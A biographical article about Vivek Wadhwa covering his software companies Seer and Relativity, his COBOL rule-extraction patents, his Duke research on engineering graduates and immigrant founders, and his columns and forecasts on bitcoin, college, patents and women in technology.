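# Vivek Wadhwa: His Career in Software, Universities and Technology Commentary

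## What did Wadhwa do before he entered academic life?

Vivek Wadhwa is an Indian-American software entrepreneur who helped build Seer Technologies and Relativity Technologies, which sold tools for writing or repairing large business programs. In the mid-2000s he moved into university research, starting at Duke, and later became a columnist and author on immigration, innovation and the risks of fast-moving technology. He now runs Vionix Biosciences, a diagnostics company. He and Singularity University, the Silicon Valley teaching organisation where he once headed the faculty, use the term "exponential technologies" for fields such as computing, AI and gene sequencing whose performance for a given price keeps doubling at roughly regular intervals. A field that doubles every two years improves 32-fold in ten years and about a thousandfold in twenty.

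Wadhwa comes from Delhi and earned a degree in computing studies in 1974 at what is now the University of Canberra. In a column for a North Carolina technology news site, he recalled that the course was one of the first of its kind and that he spent the first ten years of his career writing code. He earned an MBA from New York University in 1986. He went on to become vice president of information services at the investment bank First Boston, later Credit Suisse First Boston, a job that led him to become an entrepreneur.

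### First Boston and Seer Technologies

At the bank, Wadhwa led the development of a computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tool, a type of software that generates program code from a higher-level description of what the program should do. Demand for such tools was strong. INPUT's *CASE Market and Opportunities, 1988-1993* (1988), a market research report, called the development of new systems one of the major constraints on organisations' use of computers.

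Suppose a bank wants a program for recording bond trades. With a CASE tool, the developer describes the data (a trade has a bond, a quantity, a price and a customer), the screen where a trader enters it, and the rules, such as refusing any trade above the customer's limit. A generator then turns this description into ordinary program code. In a client-server system, the work is split between the user's machine (the client) and a central machine (the server), so the code has to run on both. The client displays the screen and makes simple checks, such as whether the quantity is a number. The server checks the limit and updates the trade record, because it holds the data that all the traders share. The generator also writes the messages that pass between the two machines. When a rule changes, the developer edits the description and generates the code for both machines again.

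Vendors competed over who should decide how to divide the work. Tech Monitor reported that one rival, Bachman, claimed its Ellipse tool did this automatically, using parameters such as the amount of data involved. First Boston's tool, High Productivity Systems (HPS), was meant to be a complete client-server system, with more than the standard software engineering features. According to WatersTechnology's *IBM/First Boston Spin-Off Pitches NTPA, Case Tools*, the bank had already used HPS to build NewArc 2000, its system for processing trades worldwide. Tech Monitor noted that NewArc used programs that ran on IBM mainframes and on PS/2 personal computers. Generated code is attractive when a system spans different kinds of machines like this.

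In 1990 First Boston and IBM turned the unit into a separate company, Seer Technologies, with Wadhwa as executive vice president and chief technology officer. First Boston had reportedly spent $150 million on development, and IBM reportedly invested $20 million. The usual source for both amounts is "Cracking the Code", a Forbes article published ten years later, in November 2000. IBM's backing itself is not in doubt, since Tech Monitor also described HPS as a First Boston tool that IBM had funded.

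Wadhwa says Seer reached 1,000 employees and $120 million in annual revenue within five years, though his website describes it as a $118 million company. Williams, in *Being slow to shift strips Seer's gears*, gives a roughly consistent revenue figure of more than $100 million for fiscal 1995, with more than 60% of the business coming from abroad. Seer's customers included Wells Fargo and Federated Department Stores. The company filed to go public in May 1995 and sold its shares that July. WatersTechnology's *Inside Seer* noted that Seer made money, which was unusual for a company that began in a financial firm's computer department.

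Seer's success ended within months. Williams reported that the company lost money for three straight quarters, starting with the last quarter of 1995, and that its shares were at $6.13 in late August 1996, down from a high of $19 the previous year. The chief financial officer left, and a new chief executive replaced the co-founder, Gene Bedell. Even First Boston, the bank that had paid for the technology, had become less enthusiastic about it. WatersTechnology's *Traders No Longer See Seer As A Cure-All At First Boston* described the bank's trading floors filling up with NeXT workstations whose software had little to do with CASE.

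Wadhwa has explained his exit in two ways. In the column he blamed big-company politics and an obsession with short-term revenue targets. In eWeek's short profile *Vivek Wadhwa* (2001), he said his controversial career move was telling the board of his last company that its strategy was "destined to fail", and added that he had been right. The losses are consistent with that, though Wadhwa is the only source for the warning. There seem to have been no hard feelings towards Bedell, since Wadhwa said in the same profile that the last book he had read was Bedell's book on persuasion.

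### Relativity Technologies and the old code problem

Seer's tool generated programs from descriptions, while Relativity, which Wadhwa founded in North Carolina in 1997, recovered descriptions from old programs. This work, known as legacy modernization, involves analysing old business programs so that programmers can document them, change them or move them to newer systems. The programs are often written in COBOL, a language from around 1960. Relativity began by helping organisations rewrite them. Wadhwa said in ADTmag's *Legacy Systems Back in the Limelight* (2001) that it changed strategy in the late 1990s because customers needed to keep using their old programs. While fixing two-digit dates before the year 2000, large companies had learned that they didn't have enough time or money to replace everything.

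The clearest account of the method is US patent 6,389,588, *Method and system of business rule extraction from existing applications*, granted in May 2002. In it, Wadhwa, Erlikh and colleagues (2002) describe a legacy system as one that stays in use after its managers leave, with each new manager knowing less about it than the last. Their example is a program that decides how often salespeople should call a customer, by a rule that no one at the company still knows. Business rule extraction means finding the statements in the old code that carry out one such policy. This is difficult because programmers rarely kept those statements together. A rule can be scattered through 4,000 lines or more, mixed with code for printing, counting and reading files.

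Here is an invented example, far shorter than any real program. Somewhere in it is a company's discount policy.

```
10  READ ORDER-FILE.
20  COMPUTE GROSS = QTY * PRICE.
30  MOVE CUST-ADDR TO LABEL-LINE.
40  WRITE LABEL-LINE.
50  MOVE 0 TO DISCOUNT.
60  IF CUST-TYPE = "T" AND GROSS > 1000
70      COMPUTE DISCOUNT = GROSS * 0.05.
80  ADD 1 TO ORDER-COUNT.
90  COMPUTE NET = GROSS - DISCOUNT.
```

The tool first parses the text into statements and named pieces of data, much as a compiler does. It then maps which statements affect which data. Line 20 uses QTY and PRICE to set GROSS, lines 50 and 70 set DISCOUNT, and line 60 determines whether line 70 runs. In a large application, the software also draws diagrams of how programs, files and screens connect, so an analyst can see roughly where to look.

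To isolate the rule, the analyst picks a variable, here DISCOUNT after line 70, and the tool traces its value backwards through the code. Line 70 uses GROSS, which line 20 calculates from QTY and PRICE. Line 60 uses GROSS and CUST-TYPE. QTY, PRICE and CUST-TYPE all come from the file that line 10 reads. The search could continue into the program that wrote that file, so Wadhwa and colleagues let the user set "blocking" points to stop it. A generic block stops the search at every statement of a given kind, such as those that read or write files, while a specific block stops it at one chosen line. With a generic block on file reading, the tool keeps lines 20, 50, 60 and 70 and drops the address label, the order counter and the net total. The remaining lines show that trade customers, type "T", get 5% off orders above 1,000.

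The analyst can also fix a value in advance. If CUST-TYPE is set to "R", for retail, the test on line 60 always fails and the rule reduces to a discount of zero. Wadhwa and colleagues call this value-based specialization. It is useful when a program handles fifty states or a dozen products and the analyst cares about only one.

In the last step, rebuilding, the tool wraps the surviving lines in a small COBOL program with separate structures for its input (customer type, quantity, price) and the data it calculates (gross amount and discount). That program must compile and do exactly what the original did. A translator then converts it to Java, C++ or Visual Basic. COBOL paragraphs become Java methods and nested COBOL records become Java classes, but the match is imperfect. For example, a COBOL field can hold exactly two digits, and Java has no such type, so the translated code has to imitate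 it. In the patent's example, which computes a day of the week, the extracted program is a hundred lines or fewer.

This work was less automatic than the marketing of the time implied. In the patent, the first step is to realise that a rule exists and matters, which people do mainly by interviewing users and talking with colleagues, with the software assisting. TDAN's *Business Rules Spotlight* (2001) listed Relativity's product, RescueWare, among the maturing tools, but cautioned readers about vendors who "almost uniformly" talked of mining business rules automatically. The product did complete real projects, and siliconindia's *Indian American firm modernizes U.S. department* (2002) carried Relativity's announcement that it had moved the North Carolina justice department's system for concealed-handgun permits to Java.

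A companion patent, number 6,346,953, deals with screens. Old mainframe programs showed text on terminals with no mouse, and the program controlled what the user could do next, whereas a graphical program waits for the user to click on something. *Method and system for recreating a user interface of an existing application* (Erlikh, Oara and colleagues, 2002) describes a method that starts by matching each field on the screen to the corresponding field in the program. The software then collects every IF statement that tests one of those fields, a step the inventors call event mining. Pressing the PF3 key to cancel counts as an event, as does typing C for the customer screen or P for the products screen. Typing a customer's name does not, because it triggers no particular action. For each event, the analyst chooses a button, a menu or a function key and specifies what it should do, and the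 tool generates the new screen. The new screen contains no business logic, so a company could put it in front of the old program without changing that program.

Both patents name the same five inventors, two of them in Russia, so they do not show how much of the work was Wadhwa's own. He is also a co-inventor on two earlier patents, one for a CASE facility and one for a system for distributing software releases. He later argued for abolishing software patents.

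### Publicity and results

Relativity, a firm of about 160 people, attracted press coverage for its Russian programmers. Fox News' *Company's Russian Brainpower Helps Software Workers Save* described programmers who had once copied American computer technology for the KGB and now customised Relativity's product at low wages. *Another first for Relativity* (Kamath, 2000) called them "former KGB agents", a different and more dramatic claim. The Wall Street Journal also wrote about the company, Forbes named Wadhwa a "leader of tomorrow", and Rediff reported that Fortune put Relativity on its annual list of "cool" companies in 2001. Intel and the Indian technology company NIIT invested undisclosed sums.

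Maley (2002) was more critical in *Mouth Piece*, a long profile in Business North Carolina, which said Wadhwa excelled as an entrepreneur but had shortcomings as a chief executive. The profile's subtitle praised his talent for promoting the company but added that observers "want to see another kind of performance". Wadhwa gave a more favorable account of that spring in an interview, Kavita Chhibber's *Vivek Wadhwa* (2007). He said that Relativity had recovered from the slump after September 2001 and was looking at 200% growth and a 24% profit for the first quarter of 2002.

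Growth of 200% is hard to judge without the starting figure, because a bad 2001 would make the increase look more impressive. There is good evidence that 2001 was bad. Wadhwa later stated in a court filing that he had lent the company about $500,000 over 2001 and 2002 and deferred part of his salary in both years. Richter, in *India fits into his theory of Relativity*, wrote that the company was "flirting with bankruptcy" when Wadhwa gave up the top job. That piece is a friendly profile of his successor, who had good reason to remember the company as struggling before the change, but the amount Wadhwa lent also suggests that it was short of money.

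### Departure and sale

Wadhwa had a heart attack in March 2002, which he says is why he eventually left the industry. *From fighting VCs to funding Hindi films* (Startup Journey, 2004) quotes a BusinessWeek column in which he wrote that investors tried to renegotiate a financing while he was still in critical care. The new terms would have given them majority ownership. He walked into the meeting uninvited, refused, and then spent months resisting a demand that he hand the company to the younger brother of a partner at one of the investment firms. He remained chief executive until January 2003, when he became chairman and Steve Maysonave, a former Intel employee he had recruited, succeeded him.

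The arrangement lasted about sixteen months. On 25 May 2004 Relativity dismissed Wadhwa "for cause" from his remaining job as an adviser to Maysonave. On 10 June the company asked a court to rule that the dismissal was justified. Wadhwa sued on 6 July for at least $295,000, according to WRAL TechWire's *Wadhwa files suit against Relativity for wrongful termination* (2004). Of that, he said, $285,866 was a loan that the company owed him on a promissory note and had failed to repay after restructuring its bank debt. He also alleged that the board had acted in retaliation and wanted to run the company without regard for its shareholders.

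Maysonave told WRAL TechWire that the complaint was full of "inaccuracies and untruths" and that Wadhwa had violated his employment agreements. He disputed the timing of the repayment but not the debt itself, saying the company had offered monthly payments because it had not met the conditions for repaying the whole sum at once. He said he hoped to settle out of court.

Relativity continued for another four and a half years. Richter reported that revenue rose 23% in 2005 and was 96% higher in the first quarter of 2006 than a year earlier, though the company would not disclose the amounts. About half its sales came from financial firms, which left it very vulnerable in 2008. One of its backers was the venture arm of Wachovia, a bank that was itself collapsing, and Maysonave said the venture arm could not lead the new funding round Relativity needed.

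Micro Focus, a British COBOL specialist, agreed in December 2008 to buy Relativity for $9.7 million in cash, according to The Register's *Micro Focus snags Relativity for $9.7m* (2008), and completed the purchase in January 2009. It acquired more than 400 customers, about 100 employees and the business-rule patent. The price was low for the field, since Micro Focus had paid $40.7 million for another COBOL toolmaker, Acucorp, the year before. It was also not far above the $6.5 million that Relativity had raised from venture investors in March 2004 alone. Neither company disclosed Relativity's revenue or profit at the sale, and Wadhwa's proceeds, if he still held shares, are not public.

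## What were his academic posts, and what did his research find?

In 2005, the year after Relativity dismissed him, Wadhwa joined Duke University's Pratt School of Engineering as an executive in residence, a post for someone from business who teaches, advises students and brings in contacts. The post requires no doctorate (Wadhwa's highest degree is an MBA) and doesn't lead to tenure, a permanent appointment that universities grant after other scholars review years of a candidate's research. Adjunct professors teach on contracts, often part-time. "Fellow" is the vaguest of these titles and can mean anything from a full-time research job to a loose affiliation. Stanford Law School's *Rock Center for Corporate Governance Academic Fellowship* describes a job that includes independent research and publication in major journals, but Wadhwa's biographies call him only a "fellow" of that center,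 so his role may have been less demanding.

None of his academic posts had tenure, so he could not count on staying at Duke when his term ended. In 2016 he told WRAL TechWire that his twelve-year term there was ending and that he didn't know the new dean, so he had looked for something near his home in California.

Profiles of Wadhwa rarely carry dates and often keep old titles, so establishing the order of his posts requires comparing them. An early biography from the World Economic Forum places him at Berkeley. Nikola Danaylov, who interviewed him for a podcast in March 2012, lists Stanford, Duke and Emory as current posts. A profile published in 2014 or later by MBRF, a Dubai foundation, lists Emory, Harvard and Berkeley as past posts, and the Center for American Entrepreneurship has since listed all his posts as past. The other evidence comes from the title pages of two of his studies,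 *America's New Immigrant Entrepreneurs* (Wadhwa, Saxenian and colleagues, 2007) and *The Anatomy of an Entrepreneur* (Wadhwa, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2009); the byline of a 2008 column, *How to Foster Tech Entrepreneurship*; and two announcements, Carnegie Mellon University's *Vivek Wadhwa joins Carnegie Mellon Silicon Valley* and WRAL TechWire's *Can a Mad Max dystopia be stopped* (2018).

| Institution | Title | Years | Source |
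|---|---|---|---|
| Duke, Pratt School of Engineering | Executive in Residence | 2005 to 2016 for Duke as a whole; this title in 2007 | Wadhwa, Saxenian and colleagues; WRAL TechWire |
| Duke, Center for Entrepreneurship and Research Commercialization | Associate Director, then Director of Research | 2009; by 2012 | Wadhwa, Aggarwal and colleagues; Danaylov |
| Harvard Law School (Labor and Worklife Program) | Wertheim Fellow; Senior Research Associate; Distinguished Fellow | 2008; 2009; from April 2018 | Wadhwa's 2008 column; Wadhwa, Aggarwal and colleagues; WRAL TechWire |
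| UC Berkeley, School of Information | Visiting Scholar | About 2011 | World Economic Forum |
| Emory, Halle Institute | Distinguished Visiting Scholar | Current in March 2012, later past | Danaylov; MBRF |
| Stanford, Rock Center for Corporate Governance | Fellow | By March 2012 until at least 2014 | Danaylov; MBRF |
| Singularity University | Vice President of Academics and Innovation; Distinguished Fellow | By March 2012; by 2014 or later | Danaylov; MBRF |
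| Carnegie Mellon, Silicon Valley campus | Distinguished Fellow | From 2016, later past | Carnegie Mellon University; Center for American Entrepreneurship |

At Carnegie Mellon he taught courses on exponential technologies, how technologies combine to disrupt industries, and what he called the new rules of innovation. The 2018 Harvard post was for a three-year project on automation and jobs with the economist Richard Freeman, who had worked with him on an earlier study of company founders. Wadhwa told WRAL TechWire that there was anecdotal evidence of automation affecting jobs "but not enough hard research".

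### Singularity University

Peter Diamandis, founder of the X Prize competitions, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil set up Singularity University in 2008 at a NASA research park in Silicon Valley. Despite its name, it wasn't accredited and gave no degrees. It ran a ten-week summer program for graduates and entrepreneurs and sold shorter courses to executives.

The school taught robotics, AI, computing, synthetic biology, 3D printing, medicine and nanomaterials. Its premise was that steady doubling in these fields would let small teams do what only governments and large companies could do before, such as supplying clean water or health care to millions of people. Students learned the current state of each technology, then looked for ways to apply several of them to one such problem. Wadhwa oversaw the academic programs, according to Danaylov. In this job he moved from studying the labor market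 to talking about technology in general. He had become known for his earlier research at Duke.

### Counting engineers

In 2005 American newspapers and politicians repeatedly warned that the United States graduated about 70,000 engineers a year, while China graduated 600,000 and India 350,000. The National Academies and the Department of Education also cited these figures, and House Democrats proposed graduating 100,000 more engineers and scientists annually.

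Wadhwa and Gary Gereffi, a Duke sociologist, had a team of master's students check the figures. The students contacted more than 200 universities in China and 100 in India, then turned to government ministries and to NASSCOM, India's software industry association. Duke University's *Framing the Engineering Outsourcing Debate*, the summary of their 2005 report, explains that the Chinese and Indian totals included three-year programs and diplomas, while the American figure covered only accredited four-year degrees. *Science* reported that the American figure also left out computer science and information technology. China's provinces had no common definition of an engineer, and a motor mechanic could count as one.

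Inside Higher Ed published the team's broad totals for 2004, and Science the narrower count of four-year degrees.

| What is counted, 2004 | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures in circulation | 70,000 | 600,000 | 350,000 |
| All degrees and diplomas in engineering, computer science and IT | 222,335 | 644,106 | 215,000 |
| Four-year degrees only | 137,000 | 351,000 | 112,000 |

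With one definition for all three countries, China's lead over the United States shrinks from more than eight to one to about two and a half to one, and India falls behind. Wadhwa preferred to compare the countries per head. On the broad totals, the United States awarded 758 degrees per million people, China 497 and India 199. On four-year degrees alone, the figures are roughly 470, 270 and 100. But a multinational deciding where to put a laboratory cares about how many people it can hire, and China was still well ahead on that measure.

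The Chinese data were also poor. In *Where the Engineers Are*, a later article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Wadhwa and his co-authors called both of their Chinese sources "suspect". One, the education ministry's yearbook, listed 442,463 four-year degrees for 2003–04, about a quarter more than the team's first count for 2004. The ministry's figures more than doubled between 1999–2000 and 2004–05, while American degrees grew by less than a quarter.

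They therefore based their case increasingly on quality. The Chinese government had decided in 1999 to expand enrollment, but over the next five years the number of technical schools fell from 4,098 to 2,884 and their staff by 24%, so classes became much larger. Companies in China told the team they felt comfortable hiring from only 10 to 15 universities. In India, where private colleges had driven the growth, employers would hire the top graduates of most universities and train them.

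The team also surveyed 58 American companies that sent engineering work abroad. About 88% offered signing bonuses to few or none of their new engineers, and respondents could fill 80% of engineering jobs within four months. Wadhwa concluded that the United States had no shortage of engineers and that companies sent work abroad mainly to save money.

Arie Lewin, a professor at Duke's business school, had reached a different conclusion in a study of offshoring. He told BusinessWeek that Wadhwa's team had looked at engineers with four-year degrees, when companies most wanted people with master's degrees and doctorates. Wadhwa replied that his survey covered things companies could count, such as how many applicants accepted an offer and how long a job stayed open. This is a good defense of the survey questions, but Lewin was right that the team had left out advanced degrees. When the team collected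 data on those degrees, it found that China was "racing ahead" in engineering doctorates and that foreign nationals were earning close to 60% of those awarded in the United States.

The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman raised a related doubt, betting that many American engineering degrees went to foreign students who would go home. He also expected the average quality of Chinese and Indian degrees to catch up within twenty years. In *Engineering Gap* (2006), Wadhwa answered that a shortage should have raised salaries, but engineers' real pay had fallen. This argument against a shortage did not address how many of the degrees went to foreign students.

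Loyalka and colleagues later gathered better evidence on quality by giving final-year students in four countries the same exam, and reported the results in *Computer science skills across China, India, Russia, and the United States* (2019). Americans scored far higher on average than students in the other three countries, and about the same as students at those countries' elite universities. The result covers only one subject, but it supports what employers had told Wadhwa's team.

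### Immigrant founders

The most influential of the Duke studies built on work by AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor. In 1999 she found that Chinese and Indian engineers ran 24% of the Silicon Valley technology businesses started between 1980 and 1998. Wadhwa, Saxenian and colleagues extended her research to all immigrants and the whole country.

Wadhwa and his colleagues took a list of about 28,800 engineering and technology companies, started between 1995 and 2005, from a Dun & Bradstreet database of firms with more than $1 million in sales and at least 20 employees. Students telephoned the companies in random order and asked whether any key founder, meaning the chief executive or the head of technology, was an immigrant and, if so, from which country. A company counted fully as immigrant-founded if at least one key founder was an immigrant, even if another was American.

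Of the 2,054 companies that answered, 520 said yes, or 25.3%. Wadhwa and colleagues gave a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, which follows from the usual formula:

1.96 × √(0.253 × 0.747 / 2,054) × √((28,776 − 2,054) / 28,775) ≈ 0.018

The first square root is the uncertainty from sampling, and the second reduces it slightly because the sample was a sizable part of the list. Scaled up, the result implied about 7,300 immigrant-founded companies with $52 billion in sales and 450,000 workers in 2005. Those totals include all of a company's sales and workers even if most of its founders were American.

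The share of immigrant-founded companies was 39% in California and 52% in Silicon Valley, but only 14% in North Carolina, where Wadhwa had started Relativity. It was 35% in semiconductors and 8% in defense and aerospace, where government contracts often require citizenship. Indians had founded 26% of the immigrant-founded companies, more than founders from Britain, China, Taiwan and Japan combined. The team also estimated that 24.2% of international patent applications filed from the United States in 2006 listed a foreign national living there as an inventor, up from 7.3% in 1998.

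Non-response makes the result less certain than its margin of error implies. The students approached 4,589 companies, and 2,535 of them declined, hung up or never came to the phone. If only 15% of those had an immigrant key founder, the true share would be about 20%. The team could argue that 83.5% of the companies they reached gave an answer, so most of the missing ones were wrong numbers and answering machines, which probably have little to do with a founder's birthplace. The database also leaves out small firms and those that had already failed.

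Estimates by other researchers vary with what they count. Hart and Acs, in *High-Tech Immigrant Entrepreneurship in the United States* (2011), found that about 16% of fast-growing technology companies had an immigrant founder. Azoulay, Jones and colleagues used government records covering far more companies for *Immigration and Entrepreneurship in the United States* (2022) and found that immigrants were about 80% more likely than people born in the country to start a company. ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank, summarised research by Chodavadia and colleagues which found that immigrants make up 20% or more of entrepreneurs across all industries, compared with 14 to 15% of the population. These studies support the finding that immigrants start more than their share of companies, but the figure of one in four is best applied only to the kind of company that the Duke students telephoned.

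The Kauffman Foundation, which promotes entrepreneurship, paid for a series of follow-up studies. The last, *Then and Now* (2012), repeated the survey for companies started between 2006 and 2012 and found that 24.3% of them had an immigrant key founder. In Silicon Valley the share had dropped from 52.4% to 43.9%. Wadhwa presented this as a sign that immigrant entrepreneurship had stalled. The national share changed by less than the first survey's margin of error, so only the Silicon Valley figure suggests a real fall.

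### The age of founders

Wadhwa's team studied who started companies, beginning with a 2008 telephone survey of 652 American-born founders at 502 technology and engineering firms. The founders' average age when they started their companies was 39, although Silicon Valley investors often favored founders in their twenties. According to SPIE's *Educated Entrepreneurs Succeed*, twice as many had started companies in their fifties as in their early twenties. Wadhwa reported that 92% had bachelor's degrees and 10% had doctorates. Only 8% came from Ivy League universities, though that was more than those universities' share of all graduates.

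For *The Anatomy of an Entrepreneur*, the team e-mailed founders in a wider range of industries and got 549 responses. The respondents were 40 on average when they started their current companies. Most had started at least one company before that, when they were younger, so CNNMoney's *The entrepreneur whiz kid myth* (2009) was wrong to report that the typical founder was 40 when launching a first company. Seventy percent were married when they launched their first business. Three-quarters had worked for someone else for more than six years, and fewer than 5% said that being unable to find a job was an important reason for starting out.

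Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledged that their results didn't apply to all entrepreneurs and that they could reach only founders whose companies were still operating. Azoulay, Jones and colleagues (2018), economists who later studied immigrant founders, noted in *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* that only 28% of the 1,800 firms in the 2008 sample had responded, which could bias the average age. Other researchers had found much younger founders, with a mean age of 31 in one set of 35 highly valued startups.

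Azoulay and colleagues then avoided the response problem by using tax and census records for 2.7 million people who started companies between 2007 and 2014 and went on to hire at least one employee. The mean age was 41.9, and for the fastest-growing one in a thousand companies it was 45, which strongly confirmed Wadhwa's figure. His surveys couldn't show whether age affected a founder's chances of success. If most founders are about 40, most successful founders will be about 40 too, even if age makes no difference. Measuring the chances also requires data on companies that failed, which Azoulay and colleagues had. They found that a 50-year-old founder was 1.8 times as likely as a 30-year-old to build one of the fastest-growing companies. Experience in the same industry helped as well. Wadhwa had been telling investors to back older founders for years before this evidence showed he was right.

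### From research to policy

The immigrant studies became the basis of a book, *The Immigrant Exodus* (2012), which The Economist named among its books of the year. In it, Wadhwa argued that the United States was driving away the people who start its technology companies. A skilled worker on a temporary visa usually applies for permanent residence through an employer. The law allows about 140,000 people a year, including family members, to gain residence this way, and normally no more than 7% can come from any one country. Indians and Chinese therefore wait longest, and anyone who leaves the employer to start a company may have to restart the application. Wadhwa's team had estimated that more than a million people, including family members, were waiting. He wanted Congress to lift the country limits and create a visa for founders.

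The queue is a plausible reason for people to leave, but his evidence that it caused an exodus is weaker. According to the Center for American Entrepreneurship, he surveyed people who had returned to India and China and found that they were doing better there. They may have left for those opportunities regardless of their visa status. The survey also can't show what share of skilled immigrants left, because it covered only people who had returned.

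Wadhwa helped conceive Start-Up Chile, a government program that began in 2010, and advised it without pay. The program offered foreign entrepreneurs about $40,000, a work visa and office space if they brought their startups to Chile, and took no shares in return. He later advised Spanish officials on attracting entrepreneurs.

In February 2012 US Citizenship and Immigration Services named Wadhwa one of six "Outstanding Americans by Choice", an award for naturalised citizens. The award recognised his commitment to the country and its civic values and did not assess his research. In his book later that year, he criticised the backlog of applications for permanent residence, which the same agency handles.

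## What did he argue as a columnist and author, and how was it received?

Wadhwa became a BusinessWeek columnist in 2004. By his own account, he published his first opinion piece in The Wall Street Journal in 2008, began writing regularly for the startup news site TechCrunch in 2009, and added The Washington Post and VentureBeat in 2011. The Post's news service sent his columns to hundreds of other newspapers. He also wrote for Foreign Policy, which named him one of its top 100 global thinkers in 2012. He was writing columns for Fortune by June 2016 and continued until at least May 2025. From 2016 to 2026, he also wrote for Dialogue, a management journal from Duke's executive education company.

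His early columns, such as "The Visa Shortage: Big Problem, Easy Fix" (BusinessWeek, October 2007), stayed close to his research. Over time he wrote more about technology in general, India and American politics, subjects on which he had experience but no comparable studies of his own. He kept writing about immigration, and in June 2024 he and the technology writer Alex Salkever argued in Fortune for a new visa for skilled workers.

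### College, patents and older founders

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, pays students $100,000 to leave college and start companies. Wadhwa opposed him in a public debate in Chicago and in several columns, including "The Pernicious Myth that You Don't Need College to Be an Entrepreneur", which PBS published in September 2013. He argued that college teaches people to get along with others, turn an idea into an invention and the invention into a company.

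The high share of graduates among the founders Wadhwa surveyed is weaker evidence for college than it seems, because people who finish college may already be more persistent or better connected than those who don't. A fair test of Thiel's program would compare the students he paid with equally talented ones who stayed in college. Thiel also selected only a few unusual people, so he could be right about them even if Wadhwa was right about nearly everyone else.

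In August 2010, Wadhwa published "Why We Need To Abolish Software Patents" in TechCrunch. He has called patents "the greatest inhibitor to innovation". A software program can use hundreds of methods that somebody may have patented, and a programmer who independently works out a patented method still infringes. But a small company can also use a patent to attract investors or a buyer. Wadhwa was an inventor himself and knew the patent system firsthand, but by 2010 he probably had nothing to lose from abolishing it.

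Wadhwa argued that investors were wrong to prefer founders in their twenties, for example in "There's No Age Requirement for Innovation" (The Wall Street Journal, October 2013). Later research with tax records has made this the best supported of his recurring arguments.

In a VentureBeat column, he connected his views on age, education and women. He wrote that young male dropouts had done well at building social media apps, but that the next technologies would combine several sciences and favor people with education and experience. He argued that women would benefit in particular because they now earned more than half of American bachelor's and master's degrees. One weakness is that this figure covers every subject, while the column was about science and engineering, where women's share of degrees was much lower in several fields.

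### Two books with Salkever

In *Your Happiness Was Hacked* (2018), Wadhwa and Salkever argued that technology companies design their products to hold people's attention, which harms people's relationships, work and leisure. A phone that only sometimes shows a welcome message works a little like a slot machine, because the user keeps checking in hope of a reward. They wanted readers to limit their own use and companies to design less intrusive products. The book was a change of tone for Wadhwa, who had spent years praising what technology would do. Its claim about happiness is harder to prove, because long hours on a phone show only that the product holds attention. To show that it makes people unhappy, researchers need to compare people who cut back with similar people who don't.

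*From Incremental to Exponential* (2020), written with Salkever and the business executive Ismail Amla for managers of large companies, argues that new competitors increasingly come from outside an industry, as several technologies improve at once. It says an established company, which already has customers, money and staff, can respond as inventively as a startup if it changes how it works. Wadhwa had been less hopeful about one such company in 2013, when PBS ran his column "Can Microsoft Be Saved? Maybe Not" and asked in its introduction whether Microsoft was going the way of the Soviet Union. Microsoft was worth around $280 billion at the time, and its value passed $3 trillion in January 2024.

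### Forecasts

Wadhwa's call on bitcoin was worse than his call on Microsoft. On 19 January 2016 The Washington Post published his column "R.I.P. Bitcoin. It's time to move on", which dismissed the digital currency as a distraction from building better systems of governance. According to *R.I.P. Bitcoin. It’s Time To Move On* (2016), an entry on Bitcoin Deaths, a website that collects declarations of bitcoin's death, one bitcoin cost $378.16 that day and $59,448 on 30 November 2026. An investor who put in $100 when the column appeared would have had about $15,720 by the later date, before fees and taxes.

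Bitcoin survived, so Wadhwa was wrong to write "R.I.P." Its price doesn't disprove his other criticisms, because Bitcoin could make its owners rich and still be a poor way to pay for things or a bad model for governing anything.

He kept to his view as the price rose. In a column for Inc. in January 2018, when a bitcoin cost around $15,000, he called it the most dangerous global scam in twenty years. Bitcoin then lost about three-quarters of its value by the end of the year, so readers who heeded the warning avoided a large short-term loss. Those who kept their bitcoin would have had about four times their money by November 2026.

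In *Why Bitcoin is The Largest Ponzi Scheme in Human History*, Wadhwa said the price might double or even quadruple, but thought it almost certain to crash "at some point". He gave no deadline, so no rise in the price could refute his forecast. The word "Ponzi" is also doubtful. In a Ponzi scheme, an organiser promises returns and secretly pays early investors with later investors' money. Bitcoin has no organiser and no promised returns, although he was right that its owners profit only if somebody else will pay more.

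Wadhwa made his most optimistic forecasts in the first half of the 2010s and discussed them in interviews such as Asia Society's *Vivek Wadhwa on 'Subtle Discrimination' and the Coming 'Star Trek Future'*. He predicted that 3D printers would make meat and help create an abundance of food. Companies now sell printed plant-based meat, and a few have sold meat grown from animal cells, but farms still supply nearly all the meat people eat. He also predicted that governments would eventually ban humans from driving, but set no deadline. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but no country has banned human drivers.

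His columns about India have a mixed record too. In June 2022 he, Amla and Salkever wrote in Fortune that India was leaping ahead on payments while Silicon Valley fantasised about Web3, a proposed internet built on the technology behind Bitcoin. That was a good judgment, as India's public system for sending money between bank accounts by phone grew from about 6 billion payments a month in mid-2022 to 20 billion in August 2025, while Web3 attracted few ordinary users. Two weeks earlier he had written that India's electric cars would "eat Tesla's lunch", but it was a Chinese company, BYD, that overtook Tesla in sales of battery-powered cars in 2025.

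### Women in technology

Wadhwa says he became interested in the shortage of women in engineering in 2006, when his dean at Duke, Kristina Johnson, told him about it. TIME's *When Men Are the Loudest Feminists* puts the turning point at a Silicon Valley awards ceremony in 2009, where his wife whispered, "Where are all the women?" He came to think that the industry was wrong to believe itself fair and that a "boys' club" was shutting women out. Wadhwa's list of his columns shows that he returned to the subject often in 2013 and 2014, writing about Dropbox, Google and venture capital firms.

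Wadhwa's first big public argument was with Twitter. In October 2013, as the company prepared to go public, The New York Times reported that its board was all male and that its only female executive officer had been in the job for five weeks. Business Insider's *Dick Costolo Just Called This Critic Of His All-Male, All-White Board* quoted Wadhwa's comment in the Times story: "This is the elite arrogance of the Silicon Valley mafia, the Twitter mafia". Dick Costolo, Twitter's chief executive, replied on Twitter that Wadhwa was "the Carrot Top of academic sources", a reference to a comedian known for his red hair and props.

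StrictlyVC (2013), a newsletter about venture capital, thought Costolo had attacked Wadhwa and ignored his argument. Costolo told another critic, the entrepreneur Anil Dash, that he had only been making fun of Wadhwa's "propensity for silly hyperbole" and hadn't mentioned the issue. He had a point about the language, since "mafia" is a strong word for a board of directors, but nobody disputed the facts about the board. Wadhwa answered in TechCrunch on 6 October with *My Response To Dick Costolo* (2013), and Business Insider reported that he also demanded a formal apology.

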